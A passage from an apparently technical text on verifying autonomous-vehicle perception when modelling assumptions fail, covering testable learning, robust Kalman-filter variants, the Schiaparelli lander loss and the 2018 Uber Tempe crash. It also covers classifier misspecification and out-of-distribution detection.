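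Their main example is a classifier called a *halfspace*, which adds up n weighted measurements and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. A vehicle might use one to decide from an echo's features whether the echo comes from an obstacle or from spray. Some unknown fraction of the training labels is wrong, and the learning algorithm has to find a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best halfspace's. Fast algorithms exist if the measurements are Gaussian. Without any assumption about their distribution, the running time of every known algorithm grows at least exponentially with n.

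Rubinfeld and Vasilyan pair the learning algorithm with a tester. Whatever the distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts the data and the learner then misses its error target. If the data are Gaussian, the tester must be likely to accept them. It may also accept non-Gaussian data, as long as the learner still meets its error target on them.

The tester estimates the *low-degree moments* of the data and compares them with those of a Gaussian. These moments are averages of products of a few measurements, such as x₁², x₁x₂ or x₁⁴. Researchers already knew that simple polynomials approximate halfspaces well on Gaussian data, which is why the fast learning algorithms work. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that this remains true even when only the low-degree moments are close to the Gaussian ones, so the tester only has to check those moments.

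The running time of the pair grows roughly as n to the power 1/ε⁴, and a follow-up study by other researchers reduced the exponent to 1/ε². For a fixed ε, this is far better than exponential growth. But when ε is 0.1, the exponent is still around 100, so the result shows what is possible in principle and is not yet practical for engineers.

The underlying idea is still useful for the braking problem. For an error variance of 0.2 m², Chebyshev's inequality could only limit the chance of a two-metre error to 5 in 100, far above the Gaussian figure of 8 in a million. If engineers also know that the average fourth power of the error is no larger than for a Gaussian with the same variance, the bound falls to 0.12 / 2⁴, or 0.75 in 100. The same kind of limit on the sixth power lowers it to about 0.2 in 100. Each additional moment brings the bound closer to the Gaussian figure, and engineers don't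 have to assume that the error is Gaussian.

The higher moments are hard to check because rare, large errors dominate them. Suppose a stray reflection makes the estimate wrong by 20 metres once in 100,000 readings. This raises the average fourth power to 14 times the Gaussian value, yet a log of 10,000 readings has a 90% chance of containing no such error. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan discard examples with very large values because they could not otherwise estimate the moments. For a range sensor those may be the dangerous cases, so engineers would have to bound their frequency separately, again using the 3/n rule.

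Some assumptions take a long time to test even in this limited way. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove this for *monotone* functions, whose output never switches from yes to no when one of n yes-or-no inputs switches from no to yes. A known algorithm learns such functions in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √n, assuming every combination of inputs is equally likely. Any learning algorithm paired with a tester for that assumption needs time that grows exponentially in n itself. So no general method can add a fast tester to every learning algorithm.

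Two later papers, *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) and *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), extend the method to assumptions about label noise. In the 2026 paper, when the data pass the test, the learner also outputs a certificate that its error is close to the best achievable.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, let the user choose a set of yes-or-no questions about each data point. The tester checks only whether the frequency of "yes" for any question differs noticeably from its frequency under the expected distribution. For the vehicle, one question might be whether an error exceeds one metre on a wet road. About 200,000 independent readings are enough to check 1,000 such questions to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 350,000 are enough for a million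 questions.

*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that check whether an unknown function has some property and may also answer "abstain". Such an algorithm may abstain only if its assumption about the data is false, and it must avoid wrong answers whether or not the assumption is true. For several properties, this needs only slightly more queries than trusting the assumption. The halfspace algorithm in a companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), uses a number of queries that grows roughly as n^(2/3), compared with roughly n for algorithms that make no assumption.

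Monotone functions are again the hard case. If all inputs are equally likely, about √n queries are enough to test whether a function is monotone. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm that fixes its queries in advance needs exponentially more if it must also detect when the inputs are not equally likely. Detecting that an algorithm's assumptions have failed can therefore be much harder than the task the algorithm was built for.

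These guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the test data. If the vehicle moves to another city, its engineers have to run the tests again.

### Sensors that fail together

Adding a second sensor could avoid the billions of test hours if the two sensors fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n trials, both fail together at most once in n² trials. Suppose a radar and a laser sensor each fail at most once in 100,000 trials, which takes about 300,000 failure-free trials per sensor to show. If their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in ten billion trials. But if one radar failure in a hundred coincides with a laser failure, the joint rate can be as high as one in ten million, a thousand times the limit for independent failures.

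Fog or heavy rain can affect both sensors, so few engineers would assume that their errors are independent overall. A more plausible assumption is that the errors are independent given the visibility. This means that once the visibility is known, also knowing the radar's error doesn't help predict the laser's. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*.

Shah and Peters prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that no general test of conditional independence can work when the quantities vary continuously. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

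This is because no two trials have exactly the same visibility. If the two errors rise and fall together, they may be dependent even at a fixed visibility, or they may both follow the same extremely fine-grained pattern in the visibility and be conditionally independent. No finite log contains enough information to distinguish these explanations, so a test that must not raise false alarms when the errors are conditionally independent can't detect when they are dependent.

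Shah and Peters also offer a practical test, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts each error from the visibility and checks whether the remaining parts of the two errors are correlated. The test works if the predictions are accurate enough, which in practice requires the errors to change fairly smoothly with visibility. Engineers may have good physical reasons to believe this, but it is another assumption to add to the list.

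This result is compatible with testable learning, where the tester only has to decide whether the algorithm will work, not whether the assumption is true. Similarly, a tester could measure how often both sensors fail at once without asking why. But showing directly that this happens less than once in ten billion trials would take about thirty billion trials without a joint failure.

### Testing in simulation

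Simulators can run far more trials than a fleet of cars. Engineers first state the *operational design domain*, the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the vehicle is meant to work, and then generate test scenes from it. Scenic is a programming language for generating such scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and engineers can sample as many as they want.

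*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such simulations with mathematical proofs. The tool draws independent scenes, simulates each one, and counts how often the vehicle meets its requirement. It then uses a standard statistical formula to calculate a lower bound on the success rate from this count, at a chosen confidence level. If there are no failures, the formula gives the 3/n rule at 95% confidence.

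Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system that takes the median of the distances measured by a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. In the example, the radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are within the guaranteed error, so the median must be too. They proved this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covers 35% of the scenes, which left the whole testing budget for the other 65%.

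After 8 hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the vehicle keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes. Testing the whole system without the manufacturers' guarantees gave a bound of 91.55% in the same time, and testing with the guarantees gave a better bound than that within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the corresponding bounds were 99.81% with the guarantees and 99.61% without them. Both examples are simplified, and a bound of 94.59% allows failures in more than one scene in twenty, which would be unacceptable on a road.

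The improvement depends on further assumptions. The tool ran no simulations for the scenes covered by the manufacturers' guarantees, so these tests can't reveal a false guarantee. Vin and colleagues also assumed that the speedometer is accurate and that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. The tool prints the whole argument as a tree, so a regulator can see which parts rest on proof, simulation or assumption.

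The simulated results also depend on the mix of scenes. Suppose a vehicle fails in 20% of rainy scenes and 1% of dry ones. If one scene in ten is rainy, the overall failure rate is 2.9%, but in a city where it rains four times as often, the rate is 8.6%. Engineers can guard against this by giving a separate bound for each kind of weather.

Simulations also depend on a model of the sensors. In the braking example, the simulated sensors add an error to the true distance. The radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead has a small profile, the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera has small Gaussian noise. Vin and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest varying the simulator's settings at random, so that the result depends less on any single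 choice. This helps with errors that the simulator has a setting for. But if nobody has programmed a shifted mounting that makes every reading two metres too long, the vehicle can pass any number of simulated trials without encountering that fault.

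## Errors missing from the noise model, and estimators that assume less

A shifted sensor mounting is an *unmodelled error source*, a cause of measurement or prediction error that the model has no term for. Other unmodelled error sources violate different assumptions of the optimality proof, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Which assumption each error violates

| Error | Example | Assumption it violates |
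|---|---|---|
| Bias | A shifted mounting makes every range reading too long | The sensor's error averages zero |
| Correlation in time | A reflection from a guard rail distorts several readings in a row | Errors at different moments are uncorrelated |
| Correlation between sensors | Fog disturbs the camera and the laser sensor together | The sensors' errors are uncorrelated with each other, as most models state |
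| Heavy tails | An echo from a metal sign occasionally puts a reading 20 metres out | The noise is Gaussian, and often also its stated variance |
| Saturation | A gyroscope that turns faster than its limit reports only the limit | A reading is the true value plus noise unrelated to it |
| Timing fault | A reading arrives a tenth of a second late | A reading describes the present state |
| Wrong dynamics | The car ahead brakes hard, but the model allows only small random changes | Changes in the state average zero, are uncorrelated and have a known variance |

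The filter for the obstacle with Q = 0.01 m² and R = 1 m² reports a standard deviation of 0.31 metres. If successive sensor errors have the same variance but a correlation of 0.9, the actual standard deviation of its error is 0.73 metres. Extra sensors also help less than the model predicts if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two sensors, averaging two of them reduces the error variance by a quarter instead of a half, and averaging more can never reduce it by more than half.

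A timing fault can be hard to find in a test. If a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old is 2 metres too long, but a reading with the same delay is correct when the vehicle is standing still in front of a surveyed target.

A single reading that is 20 metres too long moves this filter's estimate by 1.9 metres, and the error takes seven more readings to halve. A reading 200 metres too long would move it by 19 metres. One corrupted reading can therefore give the Kalman filter an error of any size, as Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*.

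### The loss of the Schiaparelli lander

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its test lander Schiaparelli on Mars in October 2016 because of a combination of these errors. The lander had almost no redundant parts, according to *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022). An inertial measurement unit measured the lander's rotation rates and accelerations, and a radar measured its distance from the ground late in the descent. The software calculated the lander's attitude (its orientation in space) by adding up the measured rotation over time, so any error in a measured rate stayed in the calculated attitude.

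Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, the report of ESA's inquiry, gives the sequence of events. The times below count from the command to deploy the parachute:

1. After about 1 second, the parachute filled and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. One rotation rate exceeded the inertial unit's range, and the unit set a saturation flag.
2. While the flag was set, the software added up a constant rotation at the limit, although the lander was really swinging back and forth. This left an error of about 165 degrees in the attitude, as if the lander were almost upside down. The swinging soon died away.
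3. After 56 seconds, the radar switched on and measured plausible distances. To get an altitude, the software multiplied the distance by the cosine of the lander's supposed angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would give an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.
4. The radar and inertial data disagreed for more than 5 seconds. After 83 seconds, the software used the radar data anyway, because its designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without them.
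5. After 86 seconds, the lander released its parachute and back shell, because the calculated altitude was below the limit for doing so.
6. The thrusters started after 88 seconds and stopped 3 seconds later. The rule for stopping them used an energy calculated from altitude and speed, and the negative altitude made this energy far too low. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up.
7. After 125 seconds, the lander hit the ground at about 150 m/s, 37 seconds before its planned landing.

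ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds and that the lander activated its ground systems as if it had landed.

The inquiry found no fault in the inertial unit or the radar. The designers had believed the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured its duration when accepting the unit or tested the unit under saturation afterwards. At an illustrative 200 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds of false rotation would add only 3 degrees. The inquiry judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had been that short.

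The designers had also expected much slower rotation, because their parachute model left out the way the canopy's area pulsates at supersonic speed. In many runs of NASA's more detailed model, the rotation was fast enough to cause saturation. ESA's team had verified the descent with random simulations that depended on the simpler parachute model. Tolker-Nielsen warns that in such a simulator "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything".

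Wrong dynamics thus led to saturation, which left a bias in the attitude. The check in step 4 detected the inconsistency, but its designers had assumed that only the radar could be at fault.

### Bounds instead of probabilities

A *set-membership filter* replaces the probability distribution of the noise with a hard limit on its size. Suppose the sensor's error never exceeds 2 metres and the distance never changes by more than 0.1 metres between readings. If the obstacle was between 18 and 22 metres away at the last reading, it must now be between 17.9 and 22.1 metres away. A new reading of 23.5 metres means it is between 21.5 and 25.5 metres away. The obstacle must therefore be between 21.5 and 22.1 metres away, so the midpoint of that interval is wrong by at most 0.3 metres. The braking proof needs this kind of guarantee. If the two intervals do not overlap, at least one of the limits is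 false.

The method also works with a biased sensor if the limit covers the bias and noise combined. Suppose the sensor reads 2 metres too long, plus or minus up to 3 metres of noise, and the engineers set the limit at 5 metres. After many readings of a stationary obstacle, the interval shrinks to about 4 metres, with the true distance at its near end. The midpoint is still 2 metres too long, but a vehicle that brakes for the near end is safe.

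The method's weakness is that the limit has to cover the worst error that can ever occur. If a stray reflection can put a reading 20 metres out, the engineers must set the limit at 20 metres or more, and most readings then give the vehicle very little information.

An *H-infinity filter* assumes a limit on the total energy of the disturbances rather than on each disturbance. This energy is the sum of the squared disturbances, each divided by the variance the model assigns to it. The filter guarantees that the sum of its squared errors is at most a chosen multiple of that energy, whatever form the disturbances take.

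For the obstacle with Q = 0.01 m² and R = 1 m², the Kalman filter has a multiple of about 1.9 and a gain of 0.095. An H-infinity filter designed for a multiple of 1.06 has a gain of 0.30. If the noise is as modelled, the H-infinity filter's error has a standard deviation of 0.43 metres, compared with 0.31 metres for the Kalman filter. Repeating the latest reading gives a multiple of 1, the lowest any filter can achieve in the long run.

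The H-infinity filter's higher gain makes it more sensitive to outliers. A reading 20 metres too long moves its estimate by 6 metres, compared with 1.9 for the Kalman filter. The guarantee still holds, but it allows an error this large because the outlier's energy is so large. Chen, Koehler and colleagues note that in many applications engineers can't reasonably assume any bound on the disturbances.

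### Giving less weight to surprising readings

Filters designed for outliers treat a large residual as evidence against the reading. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, propose the *weighted observation likelihood filter*, or WoLF. It follows the Kalman cycle but recalculates the sensor variance for every reading. In one version, the filter replaces R with

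R (1 + r² / c²)

where r is the residual and c is a constant that the engineer chooses. A residual much smaller than c leaves R almost unchanged, while a residual of 10c makes it 101 times larger. Another version ignores any reading whose residual exceeds a threshold.

The method needs about as much computation as an ordinary Kalman filter, whereas many earlier robust filters repeat their calculations several times for each reading. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) uses the same idea to make an exponentially weighted moving average robust to outliers. The obstacle filter becomes an average of this kind once its gain settles.

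The car-following example shows what this robustness costs. There the shortfall in the gap and the sensor noise both have a standard deviation of 1 metre, so the Kalman filter's estimate is half the reading. Let c be 2 metres, and suppose that one reading in 20 contains an extra error of 20 metres in either direction. The mean squared errors after a single reading, in square metres, are:

| Noise | Kalman filter, R = 1 | Kalman filter, R = 21 | WoLF, c = 2 |
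|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as modelled | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| With outliers in 1 reading of 20 | 5.50 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

WoLF's error is 17% larger than the Kalman filter's when the noise is as modelled, but about a ninth as large when there are outliers. WoLF is the better choice once more than about one reading in 1,200 is an outlier. The middle column shows a Kalman filter that uses the correct variance for the noise with outliers, 21 m². This is the best linear filter for that noise, but its error is barely below 1, the error from ignoring the sensor.

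Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that a single bad reading, however large its error, has only a limited effect on WoLF's result. This limit does not guarantee that the estimate stays close to the truth when many readings are bad.

Chen, Koehler and colleagues study a model in which each reading has a fixed probability, below one half, of being exposed to an adversary, who can replace it with any value. Their algorithm has a larger error than a filter that knows which readings are false, but they prove that the difference shrinks as false readings become rarer. The proof assumes that the remaining readings have Gaussian noise and that the linear model of the motion is correct. It also assumes that the adversary can't choose when to corrupt readings, because they show that strong guarantees of this kind would otherwise be impossible. A guard rail that distorts every reading for several seconds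 is closer to an adversary that chooses its timing than to random corruption.

### Why down-weighting does not remove a bias

WoLF does not remove a persistent bias. When the sensor's readings first become 2 metres too long, the residuals are large and WoLF gives the readings less weight. But each reading still moves the estimate slightly towards the biased value. As the estimate gets closer, the residuals shrink and the weights return to normal. The estimate ends up 2 metres too long on average, as with the Kalman filter, but it gets there more slowly.

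A stricter threshold would not solve this. If the filter rejects every biased reading, it has only its predictions left, and these become less accurate as the obstacle moves. More fundamentally, a sensor that overestimates distance by 2 metres gives the same readings for an obstacle 20 metres away as a correct sensor gives for one 22 metres away, so no calculation can distinguish the two cases from these readings alone. The engineers need other information, such as a second sensor or a target at a known distance.

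### A set of noise distributions

A *distributionally robust filter* minimises the mean squared error under the worst noise distribution in a set called the *uncertainty set*. In *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) define this set as every distribution within a chosen *Wasserstein distance*, called the radius, of a Gaussian distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

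If only the sensor noise is uncertain and its assumed standard deviation is 1 metre, a radius of 0.5 metres allows Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 metres. It also allows occasional extra errors of 20 metres, but only in about one reading in 1,600, because moving a probability of 1/1,600 by 20 metres uses up the whole radius. To prepare for the worst case, the obstacle filter must use an R of 2.25 m², which raises its reported standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.38 metres.

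Jang and colleagues extend the method to the *extended Kalman filter* (EKF), which handles non-linear equations by replacing them with linear approximations near the current estimate. They treat the approximation error as additional noise and calculate how much larger the radius must be to cover it. They report substantially fewer collisions in simulated robot navigation than with standard versions of the EKF.

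The noise must still be independent from one moment to the next, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reflection that lasts for several readings. For the approximate linear problem that the filter solves at each step, the worst distribution has the same mean as the assumed one but a larger variance. The filter still corrects its prediction by a gain times the residual, so a constant bias pulls the estimate all the way to the biased value.

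### When the dynamics are wrong

Outlier-robust filters rely on the prediction to identify bad readings, so if the prediction is wrong, they give less weight to correct readings. In the car-following example, with c at 2 metres, WoLF estimates 0.67 metres from a reading of 4 metres, but only 0.44 metres from a reading of 8 metres. Beyond a reading of about 2.8 metres, the filter's estimate of the shortfall gets smaller the more the car ahead has braked.

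*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) proposes a filter called KF-PrO for such cases. An ordinary Bayesian update averages the logarithm of the reading's probability over the possible states, whereas KF-PrO averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. The result measures how well the whole estimate, including its uncertainty, predicts the reading. A wide distribution can predict a surprising reading better than a narrow one, so a large surprise increases the reported variance, and the filter gives the next reading more weight.

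To see the difference, suppose that the gap is suddenly 4 metres short and stays that way, while the filters assume that the shortfall is constant. For simplicity, let the sensor read exactly 4 metres each time. The equations of the three filters give the following estimates, in metres:

| | Kalman filter | WoLF, c = 2 | KF-PrO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| After reading 2 | 2.67 | 1.27 | 2.19 |
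| After reading 3 | 3.00 | 1.79 | 3.07 |
| Reported standard deviation after reading 3 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.19 |

After three readings, the true shortfall lies within KF-PrO's 95% interval but outside those of WoLF and the Kalman filter. KF-PrO also limits the effect of an isolated outlier. A first reading of 20 metres would move its estimate by about 1 metre, compared with 0.2 metres for WoLF and 10 metres for the Kalman filter.

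Shen and colleagues compared such filters on a simulated object moving in two dimensions, with 500 repetitions of 1,000 steps. WoLF had the smallest error when only the sensor noise was heavy-tailed. KF-PrO did better when the object's motion departed from the model, especially when its velocity changed abruptly. A second experiment used a simplified model of the atmosphere with 60 variables. After the dynamics changed, two filters that reject outliers did worse than an ordinary EKF because they rejected one correct reading after another and were slow to adapt.

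KF-PrO has no constant for the engineer to choose, but it took 10 to 20 times as long to run as the Kalman filter. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that its theoretical properties are not yet well understood, so its good results in these experiments do not guarantee good results elsewhere.

If engineers can list the possible dynamics, they can run a separate Kalman filter for each. Kunisch and Schröder (2025), in *Deterministic Kalman Filters for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, start from a known interpretation of the filter that uses no probabilities. Its estimate is the state that requires the least disturbance energy to explain the readings. They compare three ways to handle a finite list of candidate models:

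- Average the candidates' equations and run a single filter.
- Run a filter for each candidate and average the estimates.
- Choose the state with the smallest average energy, which gives more weight to the candidates with smaller reported variances.

None of the three gives a candidate less weight for fitting the readings badly. In a follow-up, *Risk Averse Deterministic Kalman Filters for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2025), the same researchers choose the state that minimises the largest energy under any candidate. This is cautious if all the candidates are plausible, but the energy includes each candidate's past misfit, so a candidate that fits badly can have more influence on the choice. If two candidates, each with precision 1, estimate 20 and 22 metres with misfits of 10 and 2, the formula selects 20 metres, the estimate of the candidate that fits worse. Adding an unlikely model to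 the list for safety can therefore make the result worse.

### Evidence for the replacement assumption

These filters replace the Kalman proof's assumptions with others that may hold in more environments, but engineers still need evidence for the new ones. Assuming a hard limit on the sensor's error, for example, doesn't require knowing the error's distribution, but every reading must stay within the limit. If none of 10,000 independent test readings exceeds the limit, the 3/n rule shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3 readings in 10,000 do. At ten readings a second, that would still allow a violation about every five and a half minutes.

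The constant c in WoLF and the radius of an uncertainty set raise similar problems. To choose c, engineers have to know that false readings usually produce larger residuals than real events do. In the car-following example, a stray echo and a braking car can both produce a residual of 4 metres. To choose the radius, they need to know how often rare, large errors occur, and a log of ordinary length may contain none.

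Physics can sometimes justify a limit that test data can't. Even if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², after a tenth of a second it is only 5 centimetres from where it would have been at constant speed, so engineers who know its speed can put a tight limit on the change in distance between readings. But if another car cuts into the gap, the distance to the nearest obstacle may drop by 20 metres at once. The limit still holds for the original car, but the vehicle behind now has to stop for the one that cut in.

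## Objects the model has no class for

A vehicle has to identify an obstacle as well as measure its distance, because a pedestrian, a cyclist and a parked car at the same distance may behave differently in the next few seconds. A *closed-set classifier* assigns every object to one of a fixed list of classes. If its environment model is true, it makes the fewest errors on average by always picking the most probable class given the sensor data. One assumption in that model is that every object belongs to a class on the list.

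### Certainty among the listed classes

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, vehicle and bicycle, and treats them as equally likely at first. It checks each camera frame for one feature, such as a thin upright outline. In its model, a vehicle shows the feature in 5% of frames and a bicycle in 20%, independently from frame to frame. A pedestrian steps into the road and shows the feature in five frames in a row.

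Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each class by its *likelihood*, the probability of the data under that class, and divides by the total over all classes:

P(bicycle) = (0.5 × 0.2⁵) / (0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5 × 0.05⁵) = 1024 / 1025

The classifier therefore assigns a 99.9% probability to the pedestrian being a bicycle. The data fit that class badly, since a real bicycle would show the feature in all five frames only about 3 times in 10,000. But a vehicle would do so only about 3 times in 10 million, and the result depends only on the ratio between these two likelihoods, so it would still be 99.9% if both were a million times smaller.

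Setting a minimum confidence doesn't solve the problem. If the vehicle slows down whenever the top class has a probability below 95%, it slows for the first two frames and then speeds up again, because the probability of a bicycle has risen to 98.5%.

Engineers can add a class called "other". Suppose they give it a prior probability of 1%, split the remaining 99% equally between vehicle and bicycle, and assume that an unlisted object shows the feature in half of all frames:

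| Frames with the feature | Bicycle, two classes | Bicycle, with "other" added | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 4% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 75% | 24% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 34% | 66% |

The "other" class overtakes bicycle at the fifth frame, but this depends on its prior and on how often unlisted objects show the feature, and both numbers are hard to justify. If unlisted objects show the feature in 30% of frames instead of 50%, the probability of "other" reaches only 13% after five frames. If the prior is 0.1% instead of 1%, the probability reaches 16%. Engineers can measure how often bicycles show the feature by recording bicycles, but they have no recordings of objects they haven't thought of.

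Both versions of the classifier also assume the frames are independent. Successive frames show the same object in the same light, so five of them may contain little more information than one. If all five repeat a single observation, the correct probabilities are those in the first row of the table.

### Why more data does not help

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how posterior probabilities change as data accumulate. They concentrate on the true value if the model is correct, but if it is wrong, they concentrate on a set that may contain several values, and they may never settle into a fixed distribution over that set.

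Kleijn and van der Vaart prove in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that, under general conditions, the probability concentrates around the members of the model with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the average, over real data, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

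If a pedestrian shows the feature in half of all frames, the divergence from the truth is 0.22 for the bicycle class and 0.83 for the vehicle class. The difference, 0.61, is the average amount each frame adds to the log odds in favour of bicycle, so the odds typically grow by a factor of about 1.8 per frame. The 0.22 measures how badly the best class fits, but it does not affect where the probability ends up.

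The two-class example can also show the lack of convergence that Berk described. If the pedestrian shows the feature in about 11% of frames, both classes are equally far from the truth and the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 1,000 independent frames, the classifier has roughly a two-in-three chance of giving odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of one class. The odds may favour either class, and later frames can reverse them.

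A wrong model can be harmless for some purposes. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian method for fitting a curve can find the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. That model includes the right curve and is wrong only about the errors, whereas the model in the pedestrian example has no class for pedestrians.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

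The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", so it had both the right class and a class for unknown objects. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal associated with its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects and assumed they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their speed. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's previous positions.

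The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from the laser sensor, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
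| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

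The software never identified her as a pedestrian, but it could still have predicted her path from a simple record of her positions. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes, so the record would have shown her sideways movement. Prediction failed because the software lost that record each time it changed her class. When a class lasted long enough to build a new record, the software still used the goal for vehicles and bicycles, which was to travel along the lane. Even a correct label might not have led to the right prediction in time, because the software had no goal of crossing mid-block to assign to her.

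Uber's software assumed that an object labeled "other" would not move, so the "other" class made the prediction worse, even though 66% for "other" looks better than 99.9% for bicycle in the worked example. An "other" class protects pedestrians only if the vehicle allows for unknown objects moving into its path.

The braking policy was a separate failure. Uber told the NTSB that it added the one-second delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the vehicle gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the permitted maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the collision was 1.2 seconds away. A rough calculation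 from the recorded speeds suggests that the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 mph with immediate braking within these limits, and 20 to 25 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators.

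Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be optimistic.

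Uber could have foreseen the need to include mid-block crossings in the model. Operators told the NTSB that they had met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for such encounters. Uber's vehicles had already travelled the route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been an independent test without a fatal failure, the 3/n rule would only put the rate of such failures below about one in 17,000 trips.

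After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block. It also removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation is evidence that the changes fixed a known omission, but it doesn't show how the software would handle a different one.

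### Scores for unfamiliar objects

*Open-set recognition* is the task of sorting familiar objects into their classes and putting everything else into one additional class, without training examples of that class. Researchers also call it *out-of-distribution detection*, although this term can be broader. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, also counts corrupted inputs, gradual changes in the data and deliberate attacks as out-of-distribution. An out-of-distribution alarm may therefore be caused by a dirty lens rather than an unknown object.

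Most detectors calculate a score for each object and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. A neural network typically produces one number f for each class, and the *softmax* formula converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … )

The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. It has the same weakness as the Bayesian classifier, because adding a constant to every f leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the confidence score for bicycle is 99.8% whether the network produces 10 for bicycle and 4 for vehicle, or 2 and −4.

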